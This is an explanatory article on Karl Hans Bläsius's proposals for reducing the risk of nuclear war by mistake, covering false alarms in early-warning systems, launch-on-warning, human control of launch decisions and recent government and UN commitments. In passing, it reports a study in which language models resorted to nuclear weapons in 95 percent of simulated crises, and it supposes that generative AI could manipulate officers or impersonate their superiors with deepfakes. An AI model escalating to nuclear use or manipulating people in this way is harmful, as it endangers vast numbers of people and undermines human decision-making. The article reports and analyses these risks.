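# Karl Hans Bläsius's proposals for reducing the risk of nuclear war by mistake

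## How a false alarm could lead to nuclear war, and what Bläsius proposes

Karl Hans Bläsius is a German computer scientist who has worked for about four decades on the danger that a state starts a nuclear war because it wrongly believes it is under nuclear attack. He calls this "Atomkrieg aus Versehen" (nuclear war by mistake). The most likely cause would be a false alarm from an early-warning system, the network of satellites, radars and computers that a nuclear power uses to try to detect a missile attack before the missiles land. Bläsius's proposals aim to keep such an alarm from leading to a nuclear launch.

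Bläsius came to the subject from artificial intelligence (AI). *Wahrscheinlichkeiten dauerhaft größer Null* (Marischka 2026), a review of his latest book, dates his AI research from 1981, first in Karlsruhe and then in Kaiserslautern with Jörg Siekmann, a co-founder of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. He has been concerned with early warning since 1983, according to the author's note in *KI in militärischen Frühwarnsystemen* (Bläsius and Siekmann 2021). In 1987 he and Siekmann published an article on computer-based warning and decision systems in the journal *Informatik-Spektrum*. He was professor of computer science at the Trier University of Applied Sciences from 1990 to 2017.

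He also founded the initiative "Atomkrieg aus Versehen", which runs a website of the same name. Its members include Michael Staack, who teaches international relations at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, and Reiner Schwalb, a retired brigadier general and former defence attaché in Moscow. *Künstliche Intelligenz und nukleare Bedrohungen* (Bläsius, Schwalb and Staack, 2022) collects chapters by members of the initiative, politicians and others. Springer published Bläsius's own book, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Krieg* (Artificial Intelligence and War), in February 2026.

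### Deterrence and launch-on-warning

Nuclear deterrence works through the threat of retaliation, which Bläsius and Siekmann sum up in the slogan that whoever shoots first dies second. A state that can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons has a second-strike capability, and an attacker who knows this has little to gain from going first.

On this logic, the attacked state has time to ride out the attack, which means waiting until nuclear explosions are confirmed before deciding whether to retaliate. Early warning matters for retaliation when leaders doubt that enough of their forces would survive the wait. They may then want the option of launch-on-warning, which means launching their own missiles based on sensor data, before the reported attack has landed.

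The term "launch under attack" can mislead. According to *Let's go No-LOW*, a 2004 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the Pentagon uses it to mean exactly the same as launch-on-warning, while Russian military experts commonly take it to mean a strike after confirmed detonations.

### From sensor signal to launch

A stray signal could lead to a nuclear strike in seven steps: the sensor signal, its classification by computer, the alarm, an assessment by officers, advice to the leader, the launch order, and the flight of the missiles, which nobody can recall.

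Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust of a rocket, and radars detect echoes from objects above the horizon. Both also respond to other things, and Bläsius and Siekmann mention unusual light from the sun or moon, and flocks of birds. The warning time for a real launch depends on the sensor and the missile. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, gives about 15 minutes for the American radars of the early 1960s, 25 to 30 minutes for the satellites that followed, and three to seven minutes for missiles launched from submarines off the North American coast.

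Computers then have to work out what produced the signal. Bläsius and Siekmann accept that people could not do this unaided, because the objects move too fast. But they worry about the data, which they call uncertain because a rule for recognising a missile holds only with some probability, vague because brightness and size come in degrees, and incomplete because a second sensor that could confirm the first may have registered nothing.

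According to Marischka's summary of the 2026 book, Bläsius also explains the trade-off between recall and precision in classification. Recall is the share of real cases that a system detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. Moving the threshold for a "yes" improves one but worsens the other. The designers of an early-warning system can hardly accept a missed attack, so they have a strong reason to set the threshold low and accept false alarms.

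A warning system can also raise an alarm when its sensors have detected nothing. On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack got into the live displays of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not on board. In June 1980, a failed 46-cent chip replaced zeros with twos in routine messages, so first 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles appeared to be on their way. SAC's bomber crews started their engines.

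Officers must then judge whether the alarm is real. In June 1980 they held a threat assessment conference, checked the raw sensor data and found no launch, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts. This check is less reliable when the sensor is at fault. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon registered an object in space as a submarine-launched missile, which also led to a conference, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*.

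Officers also judge an alarm by its context, which Bläsius and Siekmann consider very important. In quiet times, people who doubt an alarm assume it is false. In a crisis, they look for a cause, and if an unrelated event at the same time seems to explain the alarm, they may mistake the coincidence for confirmation.

The odds of an attack after an alarm equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely such an alarm is during a real attack than without one. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that factor is 1,000. If officers had put the chance of an attack that night at one in a million, the alarm raises it to about one in a thousand, and they will look for a fault. If a war is under way and they had put the chance at one in a hundred, the same alarm makes the odds about ten to one in favour of an attack.

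The alarm of November 1979 reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. The National Security Archive quotes an account by Robert Gates, a former member of the National Security Council staff. In his account, a call at three in the morning told Brzezinski of some 250 missiles, and a second call put the number at 2,200. He was a minute away from calling Carter when a third call reported that the other warning systems showed no launches. Yet NORAD briefers later told a senator that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start, so if both accounts are right, the alarm reached Brzezinski before their doubts did.

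Brzezinski reckoned that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, allows a president perhaps ten. A leader with a second-strike capability could still decline to fire, and Staack, Bläsius and Schwalb (2022), in *Atomkriegsrisiko aus Versehen und Ukraine-Krieg*, writing four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, treat this as the course one would expect. But they see several reasons why a leader might not wait:

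- Intact forces can strike more easily and more effectively than forces that have just taken a hit.
- A leader who already expects an attack will tend to believe the report.
- A country whose existence is in danger may have been considering nuclear weapons anyway.
- The leader may want to give the order in person, since after the impact he may no longer be able to.

A missile launch cannot be reversed once it has been ordered. The US Strategic Air Command could send up its bombers on a doubtful warning and recall them later, but it could not do this with missiles, as Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975) explain in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*.

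### The moonrise alarm of 5 October 1960

In an early American case, the crew correctly judged an alarm to be false. On 5 October 1960, a new US radar site at Thule in Greenland, the first part of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), sent NORAD signals that indicated a massive Soviet attack. Bläsius and Siekmann (2021) use the episode in *Unintended nuclear war* to show the value of political context. They write that the crew decided the alarm must be false because the Soviet head of state was visiting New York.

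*History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, Ray's declassified study for the US Air Defense Command, confirms the alarm but gives a different reason for its dismissal. The rising moon entered the lower of the radar's two fan-shaped beams and, 20 minutes later, the upper one. This set off alarm level five at NORAD, then the highest. The computers should have predicted an impact area for a real missile, but they predicted none, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. Ray does not mention the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

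In another version of the story, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, asked over the telephone where Khrushchev was. When he learned that Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, he thought it very unlikely that Moscow would launch an attack that would probably kill its own leader. The officers may have had both this and the technical reason in mind. Wright notes that accounts differ even on whether the staff stayed calm or came close to panic. The official history supports only the technical reason, so the case is weaker evidence for the role of politics than Bläsius and Siekmann suggest, and it better supports the value of a second, independent check.

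The technical cause was a radar echo from the moon, which the designers had not considered. In 1957 the Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but had not listed the moon. BMEWS could detect missiles out to some 3,000 miles, and although the moon is nearly a quarter of a million miles away, its echo was strong enough to register. By one account, the software dropped digits from the distance, so the source seemed to be only about 2,200 miles away. Thule also still lacked its tracking radar, which was partly meant to reduce false alarms. The Air Force had postponed it for lack of money, and construction began only that month.

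Engineers soon found a way to keep lunar echoes out of the computer. According to Ray, vehicles near the antennas then caused false reports, as did signal generators that technicians used for maintenance. Next, satellites and their fragments caused false reports until a modification in July 1961. The engineers fixed each of these faults only after it had produced false alarms.

### How often it happens, and why Bläsius expects the risk to grow

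*Let's go No-LOW* cites a count by the Center for Defense Information, a research organisation in Washington, which found that warning systems wrongly indicated a missile attack on the United States 20,784 times from 1977 to 1984, about seven times a day. Most of these indications were not nearly serious enough for a telephone call to the president. Just over 5 percent, or roughly one every three days, needed even a second look. The count covers only one country and stops in 1984. Bläsius and Siekmann say that false alarms still occur regularly but normally stay secret, and that many of the known ones came to light only decades later.

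*KI in militärischen Frühwarnsystemen* predicts that the risk of nuclear war by mistake will rise sharply over the coming years and decades. One reason it gives is that new weapons such as hypersonic missiles shorten the warning time, though submarines had already cut it to a few minutes in the 1960s. Another is that sensors have to tell missiles apart from a growing number of drones, satellites and pieces of space debris. The satellite alarms of 1961 are a precedent for this problem.

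They worry about cyberattacks because an intruder could manipulate a warning system's components or data, with effects that nobody can calculate in advance. Staack and colleagues add that cyberattacks between Russia and NATO states would raise tension, which would make any error in a warning system more dangerous.

Bläsius and Siekmann also point to the larger number of nuclear powers, which have early-warning systems or will build them. According to Wright, China had no such system in 2015 but seemed to be moving towards launch-on-warning, and Wright expected it to run into the same sort of surprises that the Americans and Soviets had when their systems were new.

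Their last reason is that climate change will cause more political crises by making some regions uninhabitable and water scarcer. This may matter most, because a crisis changes how officers interpret every alarm, whatever its technical cause. The combined effect of the engineering trends is harder to judge, since better sensors and software could offset some of them. Bläsius and Siekmann don't estimate how much the risk will increase. Bläsius also makes a stronger claim, that accidental nuclear war is certain to happen eventually if the risk stays above zero, and this needs a separate argument.

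### Where his remedies would break the chain

In *Unintended nuclear war*, Bläsius and Siekmann state that a computer must not make the final decision to launch a counterattack. A person can disbelieve the warning on the screen, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in September 1983. But Bläsius and Siekmann expect little from this rule alone, because people with only a few minutes to decide can usually do no more than trust the system.

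If states gave up launch-on-warning, an alarm alone could not lead to a launch order, because no missile would be fired until explosions had confirmed the attack. In *KI in militärischen Frühwarnsystemen*, Bläsius and Siekmann call using early warning to launch before impact "grundsätzlich untragbar" (fundamentally unacceptable), whether people, machines or both make the decision.

Their reasoning implies lower alert levels, which make weapons take longer to launch, and a longer decision time. If the problem is that nobody can check an alarm in so few minutes, more time should help the officers and the leader. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, an entry from bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, explicitly calls for agreements on the alert mode of nuclear weapons. It also calls for more trust between nuclear powers,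 a better exchange of information about early warning, and a ban on automatic decisions to use nuclear weapons.

De-escalation acts earlier, by influencing how officers assess an alarm. Staack and colleagues call it the need of the hour and want more crisis communication between the Russian and US military leaderships. In the calculation above, de-escalation lowers the probability that officers assign to an attack before the alarm sounds. A working line to the other side would also let them ask about the alarm.

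Arms control could also protect the assessment of an alarm if it kept out weapons that shorten the warning time, though this is an inference from the dangers Bläsius and Siekmann list. Disarmament would reduce the number of weapons, so a mistaken order would do less damage or there would be nothing to launch. This matters to their argument because they expect a state that believes it faces a mass attack to respond with many weapons, and they fear a nuclear winter as a result.

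Bläsius has publicly backed disarmament. He signed Darmstädter Signal's *Offene Briefe an SPD und Grüne*, open letters to two German parties. The signatories want Germany to ratify the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has been in force since January 2021 but which no nuclear-armed state has joined. They also want the German government to distance itself from nuclear deterrence and press its NATO partners for disarmament talks. Bläsius is much less hopeful about arms control for military AI. Marischka quotes his view that agreements and inspections are hardly possible for software that anyone can copy, encrypt and send over the internet.

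## Keeping humans in control of the decision to launch

According to Bläsius and Siekmann, the German public largely agrees that no machine should decide to kill people. Most people who say this are thinking of autonomous weapons, but Bläsius and Siekmann want the same rule to apply to the response to early-warning alarms. Requiring a person to make the final decision is usually called keeping a "human in the loop".

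### Why better AI would not make the verdict certain

Bläsius and Siekmann's case against letting a machine decide is mainly technical. They start with a rule that always holds: a child of my child is my grandchild. A computer that applies this rule to true facts gets true results. Most everyday knowledge is less reliable, for reasons they illustrate with cars and birds:

- A rule is uncertain if it holds only with some probability. The owner of a car is usually the person who drives it, but the owner's daughter may have borrowed it.
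- A statement is vague if it can be true to a degree. "A heavy car needs a lot of fuel" has no sharp line for "heavy" or "a lot", so a program might give such properties a truth value anywhere between 0 and 1.
- Information is incomplete if the program has to fill a gap with what is typical. It assumes that a bird can fly until it learns that the bird is an ostrich.

AI researchers have methods for all of this, but the conclusions hold only with some probability. A program can detect a wrong conclusion only if it contradicts other data the program has. If the readings look like a missile and nothing contradicts them, the program cannot detect the mistake. A second sensor that registers nothing doesn't rule out a missile, because some new missiles can maneuver to avoid detection.

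Bläsius and Siekmann argue that a computer program that ignored the political situation would make every false alarm dangerous, even in peacetime, while one that also considered it would depend on highly vague, uncertain and incomplete data. Bläsius returned to this problem in a 2024 article for *AUSDRUCK*, the magazine of the German anti-militarist group Informationsstelle Militarisierung, where he calls it fundamental and expects it to remain however good AI becomes.

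Better AI could improve the trade-off between recall (the share of real missiles that the system reports) and precision (the share of its reports that are real), but it might not eliminate it. The computer scores each signal and reports a missile if the score is above a threshold. Suppose engineers test the system on 1,000 signals, of which 10 come from real missiles (the numbers are made up). With a high threshold, it reports 10 signals, of which 7 are real, so it misses three missiles, and recall and precision are both 70 percent. If the engineers lower the threshold until the system catches all 10 missiles, it also reports 90 harmless signals, so recall rises to 100 percent but precision falls to 10 percent. A better classifier would give most of those 90 signals lower scores and so raise fewer false alarms. But if sunlight on a cloud and the exhaust of a rocket produce the same readings,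 they get the same score, and no threshold can separate them.

Nobody can measure what share of real nuclear attacks a warning system would detect (its recall), because no country has ever been attacked with nuclear missiles. Every warning of such an attack so far has been false. Engineers can observe test launches, but they can rehearse a mass attack only in simulation.

Other technologies became safer through trial and error. After a Tesla crashed because its software misclassified a truck's tarpaulin as open road, developers improved the software. Designers of early-warning systems can't rely on this method, because a failure could start a nuclear war. Simulations can't fully replace it, because they include only the disturbances that somebody thought of, and designers can miss some, as those of the radar at Thule did with echoes from the moon.

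All this shows that a machine's verdict can be wrong, but a person's might be no better, since people have to work from the same data. Bläsius and Siekmann accept this and compare two cases that support opposite conclusions.

### The airliner and the five missiles

On 3 January 2020 the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani with a drone. Iran attacked American positions in Iraq a few days later. Shortly afterwards, on 8 January, an Iranian air defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people aboard. The air defence crew had been expecting war or an American attack and mistook the plane for a cruise missile.

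Bläsius and Siekmann think a machine might have judged better here. The radar signal was too large for a cruise missile, and a computer might have had time to look at other information, such as flight plans.

The other case is from 26 September 1983, when a satellite of the Soviet early-warning system reported five intercontinental missiles heading from the United States. The satellite passed its checks, so the rules required Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, to report the warning to his superiors. He decided it was probably a false alarm because he thought the Americans were unlikely to attack with only five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and relatively untested, as Messmer notes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025). The satellite had responded to sunlight.

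Bläsius and Siekmann suspect that a machine going by the data would have been more likely to judge the attack real. They add that Petrov hoped the alarm was false and did not want to be responsible for millions of deaths.

They credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear exchange, and Messmer also writes that Petrov saved the world from one. No one can know that he did, because his job was to report the warning, and his superiors would still have had to believe it and act on it.

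Both the Iranian crew and Petrov gave their expectations more weight than the sensors. The crew misread good data and 176 people died, whereas Petrov stopped a false alarm by distrusting bad data. Bläsius and Siekmann conclude that neither people nor machines are better in general. A human decision can depend on who happens to be on duty and their state of mind. A machine's decision depends on the features its programmers chose or the data it learned from, and nobody can foresee how these will affect its decision in a particular alarm.

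In his 2024 article Bläsius adds that Petrov's reasoning rested on luck. The satellite apparently reported a launch whenever a light signal crossed a certain threshold, which happened five times over several minutes. It could also have happened only once, or every second. With a report every second, Petrov would have seen a hundred or more launches, and Bläsius thinks he would presumably have had to react differently.

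A warning of a hundred launches would have removed Petrov's main reason for doubt. But in the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers dismissed warnings of even more launches because other sensors showed none. So the danger in Bläsius's example depends on whether Petrov or his superiors could have checked other sensors in time.

Neue Entspannungspolitik's *Dokumentation des SWR*, a summary of a German broadcast that featured Bläsius, makes a simpler argument for leaving the decision to people. They make mistakes too, but after an alarm they have so far always decided against a nuclear strike, and they know what their decision would mean. Their understanding of the consequences is a good reason to keep them in control. Their record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a single decision to strike could have meant nuclear war, and few people might have survived to examine the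 record.

### Sham control

In the 2024 article, Bläsius warns that keeping a human in the loop could be "Scheinkontrolle" (sham control). An automatic verdict often comes from a formula that combines hundreds of weighted features, and checking it could take hours or days. Officers with a few minutes can only accept the verdict or reject it without being able to say why.

He expects this to get worse as the machines improve. Each correct result makes people trust the machines more, which makes it harder to object the next time. Officers might also expect more blame for a mistake if they overruled the machine than if they followed it. Petrov's case supports this worry, since he was right but still received an official reprimand for not following protocol, according to Messmer.

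How much human review reduces the risk of a mistaken launch depends on how often people reject false alarms. Suppose computers pass ten serious false alarms to the officers over some period. If the officers have their own grounds for judging each one and reject nine, only one reaches the leader, whereas all ten do if the officers have no such grounds and accept whatever the computer reports.

Messmer gives two examples from conventional war that look more like the second situation. In 2003 the American Patriot air defence system shot down several friendly aircraft even though human operators were in the loop. Israel's target-identification system, Lavender, reportedly has a high error rate, and its operators reportedly lacked time to verify its recommendations. These cases are better evidence for sham control than a hypothetical about Petrov. They may still overstate the problem for nuclear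 weapons, because an officer who knows that millions of lives are at stake will probably look harder for a reason to doubt.

Officers also don't always have to retrace the computer's calculation. In June 1980, they took far less than a day to check the raw sensor data and see that it showed no launch. Bläsius suggests that people might find it easier to go against the computer's assessment if they had information it lacked. This would mean keeping some information from the computer, even though anyone who wants it to be more accurate will want to give it everything available.

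An AI system that predicts wars could also weaken the officers' independence. In March 2018 the German armed forces started a project called Preview, which uses AI to predict crises and wars from internet sources, military and economic databases and intelligence. Bläsius and Siekmann know of no link between Preview and early warning, but they can imagine officers in an alarm conference having access to such a system. If it were predicting a war at the time, this could strongly influence how they judge the alarm. They might take the prediction as confirmation, although it would contain no evidence of missiles in the air.

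Bläsius also worries that AI could manipulate a person into starting a nuclear war. He considers this question more important than whether an AI system could start one by itself, which he thinks is theoretically possible but very unlikely. Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT could learn techniques of psychological warfare and put politicians or officers under massive pressure. bidt describes a more specific danger, in which attackers use deepfakes, convincing AI-made imitations of a real person's voice or face, to impersonate superiors in the conference that assesses an alarm.

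Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, provides some evidence for the first step, reporting that deepfakes and automated disinformation have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. But ordering a nuclear strike would take much more than believing a fake picture. Someone impersonating a superior would also have to get into a military conference at the moment of an alarm, or the attackers would have to cause the alarm as well. The more plausible danger may be that months of fabricated evidence about an enemy will make a leader readier to believe a false alarm.

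In 2021 Bläsius and Siekmann had already concluded that the survival of humanity must not depend on the decision of a single person or a machine. They consider a human in the loop necessary, but their conclusion goes well beyond that. A state could keep a human in the loop and still leave the launch decision to one frightened person with a few minutes to make it. Their conclusion requires states to stop planning for such a decision at all.

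### What governments have promised

Official commitments mostly concern the narrower demand. Marischka reports that Bläsius, in his 2026 book, mentions a bill that American politicians introduced in 2023. It would have banned the use of federal money to develop autonomous systems that can launch nuclear weapons without appropriate human control. Bläsius doubts that such limits could hold permanently, even if governments wanted them to.

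Congress later addressed the subject in Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which Singer writes calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. He describes it as a statement of principle, whereas the 2023 bill would have cut off funds.

On 16 November 2024 China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording still allows AI to detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response, as long as a person makes the final decision. It is therefore narrower than Messmer's description of it as an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions.

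France and the United Kingdom go further. Their stated policy is to keep humans in control of and involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" matters because early-warning systems, where Bläsius sees the problem, inform the decision to launch.

The preamble of UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), cites both statements but no similar one from Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. In the resolution, the Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

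The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents: the United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. No nuclear weapon state voted in favour, as Mennesson and Harjani note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026). China, which had made the 2024 affirmation with the United States, was not among the opponents either, so it abstained.

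France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against a principle they had endorsed, possibly because the Assembly asked for more than they had promised. It called for human control over the whole command system and for public doctrines, and it tied both to the elimination of nuclear weapons.

The United States gave a broader reason for opposing a separate resolution on military AI in general. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation warned of a global regime "designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The delegation made this objection to the general resolution, though the same concern may also have influenced its vote on the nuclear one.

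The General Assembly resolution does not bind states, and it doesn't specify how much time or what information the human in control must have. In the preamble, the Assembly worries that AI could shorten the time to respond, which is close to Bläsius's concern. But its remedy is human control, and Bläsius fears that short response times would leave humans in control in name only.

The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) issued another declaration at the treaty's first review conference. They called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report. They also warned that AI in command systems could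 raise the risks and, unlike the Assembly, explicitly named early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, so the declaration commits none of the governments it addresses.

### Could AI give leaders more time?

Messmer is more hopeful about AI in early warning than Bläsius is. AI can recognise patterns faster than people and analyse data more comprehensively, so it could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. This would reduce the risk of nuclear war.

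Faster analysis is compatible with keeping a human in the loop, and it could even make the human's role more meaningful. But it saves only part of the time that computers and analysts would otherwise use, and the total time between detection and impact still depends on the missile and the sensors. An extra minute could be enough for another telephone call, like the one that reassured Brzezinski in 1979, but not for a full check, which Bläsius thinks might need hours or days.

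Messmer also gives reasons for caution. Neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, reach results that are hard to explain and that people can't always reproduce. Rule-based programs are more consistent because they follow the same steps each time. There is also very little data from nuclear crises, so a system trained on other crises may miss or misinterpret signals. AI would probably help most with tasks whose results officers can quickly check, such as finding the raw data from a second sensor. If it only delivers a verdict sooner, people have more time to consider the verdict but still can't assess it.

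### Would any government hand over the decision?

Singer thinks the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons is misplaced. He mentions a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises, but he doesn't expect any government to give a model that power. He argues that political leaders would not give up the most important decision of their lives, and that in a democracy, proposing it would end careers. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch. Singer also cites a review of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which mentioned AI for nuclear decisions.

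He also argues that automation has less military benefit for nuclear weapons than for conventional ones. Armed forces want AI for finding and hitting moving targets in fast conventional fighting, but nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners have chosen in advance.

The Soviet system Perimeter may be a counterexample. Marischka quotes Bläsius's account that the Soviet Union developed it in the 1980s and that, under certain conditions, it could allegedly carry out a massive retaliatory strike without human control. This allegation is too uncertain to support a strong conclusion, but it suggests a motive that Singer's argument doesn't cover. A leader may want to ensure retaliation after his death, even if he would never let a machine decide while he is alive.

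Singer and Bläsius both consider it very unlikely that an AI will start a nuclear war by itself. They differ more on how leaders would treat an AI's advice. Singer argues that leaders would not blindly follow a machine against their own judgement. He compares the decision to choosing a Supreme Court nominee, and for a question like that the argument is convincing, because a president has his own views on it. But to know whether missiles are in the air, a president depends on the warning system and the officers who read it, and he can't check the computer's assessment if they can't.

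Singer believes that Biden and Xi found it easy to agree on human control because neither would have considered anything else. If so, their promise rules out something they were not going to do. It also does little about the case that worries Bläsius most, in which a person orders a launch because of a computer error.

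## Giving up launch-on-warning, lowering alert levels and lengthening decision time

Bläsius and Siekmann base their case against launch-on-warning on deterrence. A state with a second-strike capability loses little by waiting, but if it fires on a false alarm, it starts the war it was trying to deter.

A short calculation shows how strongly this favours waiting. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, L the harm done by launching on a false alarm, and D the extra harm of having waited if the attack was real. Launching is the better choice only if

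p × D > (1 − p) × L

In other words, the odds that the attack is real must exceed L divided by D. If, for illustration, D is a tenth of L, the leader would need odds of better than ten to one, about what the same alarm produced in the wartime example in the first section. If the second-strike capability is so secure that D is only a hundredth of L, the odds must be better than a hundred to one. D is small partly because launching early doesn't stop the missiles already on their way.

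Bläsius and Siekmann reject launching before impact outright, without making this kind of calculation. They object to only one use of early warning, so a state that agreed with them could keep its satellites and radars and still use a warning to get its leaders to safety.

### Why a leader might fire anyway

States adopted launch-on-warning because they feared that a massive first salvo against missiles, command posts and communications would prevent retaliation, according to *No Launch on Warning*, a paper by the physician Phillips for the Canadian Network to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. Solid rocket fuel made a fast enough launch possible from around 1960. At about the same time, American tests showed that a nuclear explosion at high altitude sends out an electromagnetic pulse that disrupts unshielded electronics over a wide area. A state that waited might therefore be unable to get its launch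 orders through.

The fear of losing the command system persists. Winnefeld (2019), a retired American admiral, writes that the United States developed the ability to respond before an attack destroys most of its nuclear forces, their command system and even the president. But he thinks the time pressure creates unacceptable risks that the president will fail to respond to a real attack or will respond to a false one.

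Staack and colleagues give four reasons why a leader might not wait, and the remedies address some better than others. Intact forces strike more effectively than damaged ones, but this matters much less for submarines at sea than for missiles in silos. A leader who already expects an attack will tend to believe the alarm, but waiting gives him time to find out if it is false. A leader who was considering using nuclear weapons anyway is harder to restrain, because he could attack without an alarm. A leader who fears he won't live to order retaliation could give a conditional order in advance.

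In an article for IMI (2024), Bläsius writes that officers who judge an alarm to be real cannot tell for certain what kind of missile is coming or whether it carries a nuclear warhead. They must also assume that the sensors have missed some missiles. To protect their country they have to plan for the worst, so the better the enemy's missiles are, the sooner they have to consider launching on warning. He therefore expects new missiles in Germany to raise the risk of nuclear war by mistake, even if nobody intends to use them first.

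### How many minutes there are

American and Russian missiles can hit their targets in less than 30 minutes, according to Andreasen's *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear Use by Increasing Leadership Decision Time*, a 2021 paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organisation that works on nuclear risks. Phillips allows at most 20 minutes for people to call a conference, assess the warning, reach the president and get a decision. That leaves about ten minutes of a 30-minute flight to detect the missiles, send the order and launch. If the president gets three to seven minutes, as Brzezinski estimated, the officers have the other 13 to 17.

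A missile from a submarine near Norway could reach Moscow within 15 minutes. If detection, orders and launch again took ten minutes, the conference and the president would have a total of five minutes.

Something similar happened on 25 January 1995, when Russia's early-warning system detected a scientific rocket off the Norwegian coast, in an area where American submarines operate. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch, but the message had not reached the military. For the first time, President Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase" was activated so that he could order a strike. It became clear after about eight minutes, only a few minutes before the deadline for a response, that the rocket was heading out to sea. The Russian procedure therefore apparently allowed only a little more than five minutes.

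Missiles from submarines off the North American coast would give three to seven minutes' warning, which by this calculation leaves no time. Launch-on-warning could not save the nearest targets, including a president in Washington, though it might save silos farther inland.

A hypersonic glider would not arrive much sooner than an intercontinental missile launched from the same place, because intercontinental missiles already fly at more than 20 times the speed of sound. But the glider flies lower and can change course, so ground radars detect it later and its target may stay unclear until shortly before impact. Satellites can still detect the hot exhaust of the rocket that launches it, so the time lost is mainly time in which radar could confirm or contradict the satellite warning. The 1979 alarm ended because other sensors did not confirm it.

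If a state waits out a reported attack before retaliating, it no longer has to decide before the missiles arrive. Early warning predicts when the first missiles should land, and if that time passes without an explosion, the alarm was false. With intercontinental missiles, this takes no more than half an hour. Avoiding a mistaken launch then does not depend on someone being as calm or as sceptical as Petrov. The Norwegian rocket would still have caused some anxious minutes, but as Phillips points out, it was unarmed and could not have caused the nuclear explosion required for retaliation.

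### Changing the orders

A rule against launching on warning, physical changes that slow a launch, and other ways of giving leaders more time are separate measures, though people often confuse them. For example, a state can adopt the rule and still keep every missile ready to fire.

Under the procedure Phillips suggests for this rule, if officers think a warning may be real, the crews prepare to launch and the president decides in advance whether to retaliate if the attack proves real. If he decides to retaliate, the silos receive perhaps half of the launch code. They get the rest only if bomb alarms, which are sensors near military bases and large cities, detect a nuclear explosion at the predicted time. The missiles could then launch within about a minute. If there is no explosion, the order lapses and the crews stand down.

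This would suit a leader who wants to give the order in person. But it is much faster than the procedure Bläsius and Siekmann have in mind, in which the attacked state waits for the impact and then still has enough time to respond. Under Phillips's plan, the president decides before he knows what has been hit, so the explosion of a single missile launched without authorisation could trigger a full retaliatory strike. A longer wait would let the president find out what had happened, if he and his communications survived.

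The reports of explosions also have to be reliable. On 24 November 1961, the headquarters of the US Strategic Air Command lost all contact with NORAD and with the three radar sites that watched for missiles. This could have meant an attack, so bomber crews started their engines. The headquarters then radioed a bomber near the radar site at Thule. The bomber's crew contacted the site and learned that nothing had happened. All the supposedly independent lines ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a small fire had cut them. If the rule had been to retaliate when the headquarters lost contact with the bases, the fire could have started a war. Phillips's rule is safer because it requires a report of an explosion.

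Either the United States or Russia could also adopt Phillips's plan alone. He estimates that this would immediately cut the risk of accidental war from a false warning by about half, even if the other government never found out. For illustration, he assumes a risk of 1 percent a year, which gives a 26 percent chance of at least one disaster in 30 years. If each country contributed half of that risk and one gave up launch-on-warning, the 30-year chance would fall to 14 percent.

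The same arithmetic is the basis for Bläsius's claim, which Marischka quotes, that an event whose probability stays above zero is certain to happen eventually. This is true if the yearly risk is constant. At 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through 300 years is about 5 percent, and it keeps shrinking. But if the risk started at 1 percent and halved every year, the chance of the event ever happening would be less than 2 percent. So humanity would have a good chance of avoiding nuclear war by mistake if states kept reducing the risk fast enough, even if it never reached zero.

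The Carnegie Endowment (2015) published a proposal for the United States and Russia to give up launch-on-warning together. Both would also stop exercises in which their forces practise launching on information from early warning. Ending these exercises would make the promise more credible, since crews who never rehearse a procedure are less likely to use it in a crisis.

### Slowing the missiles down

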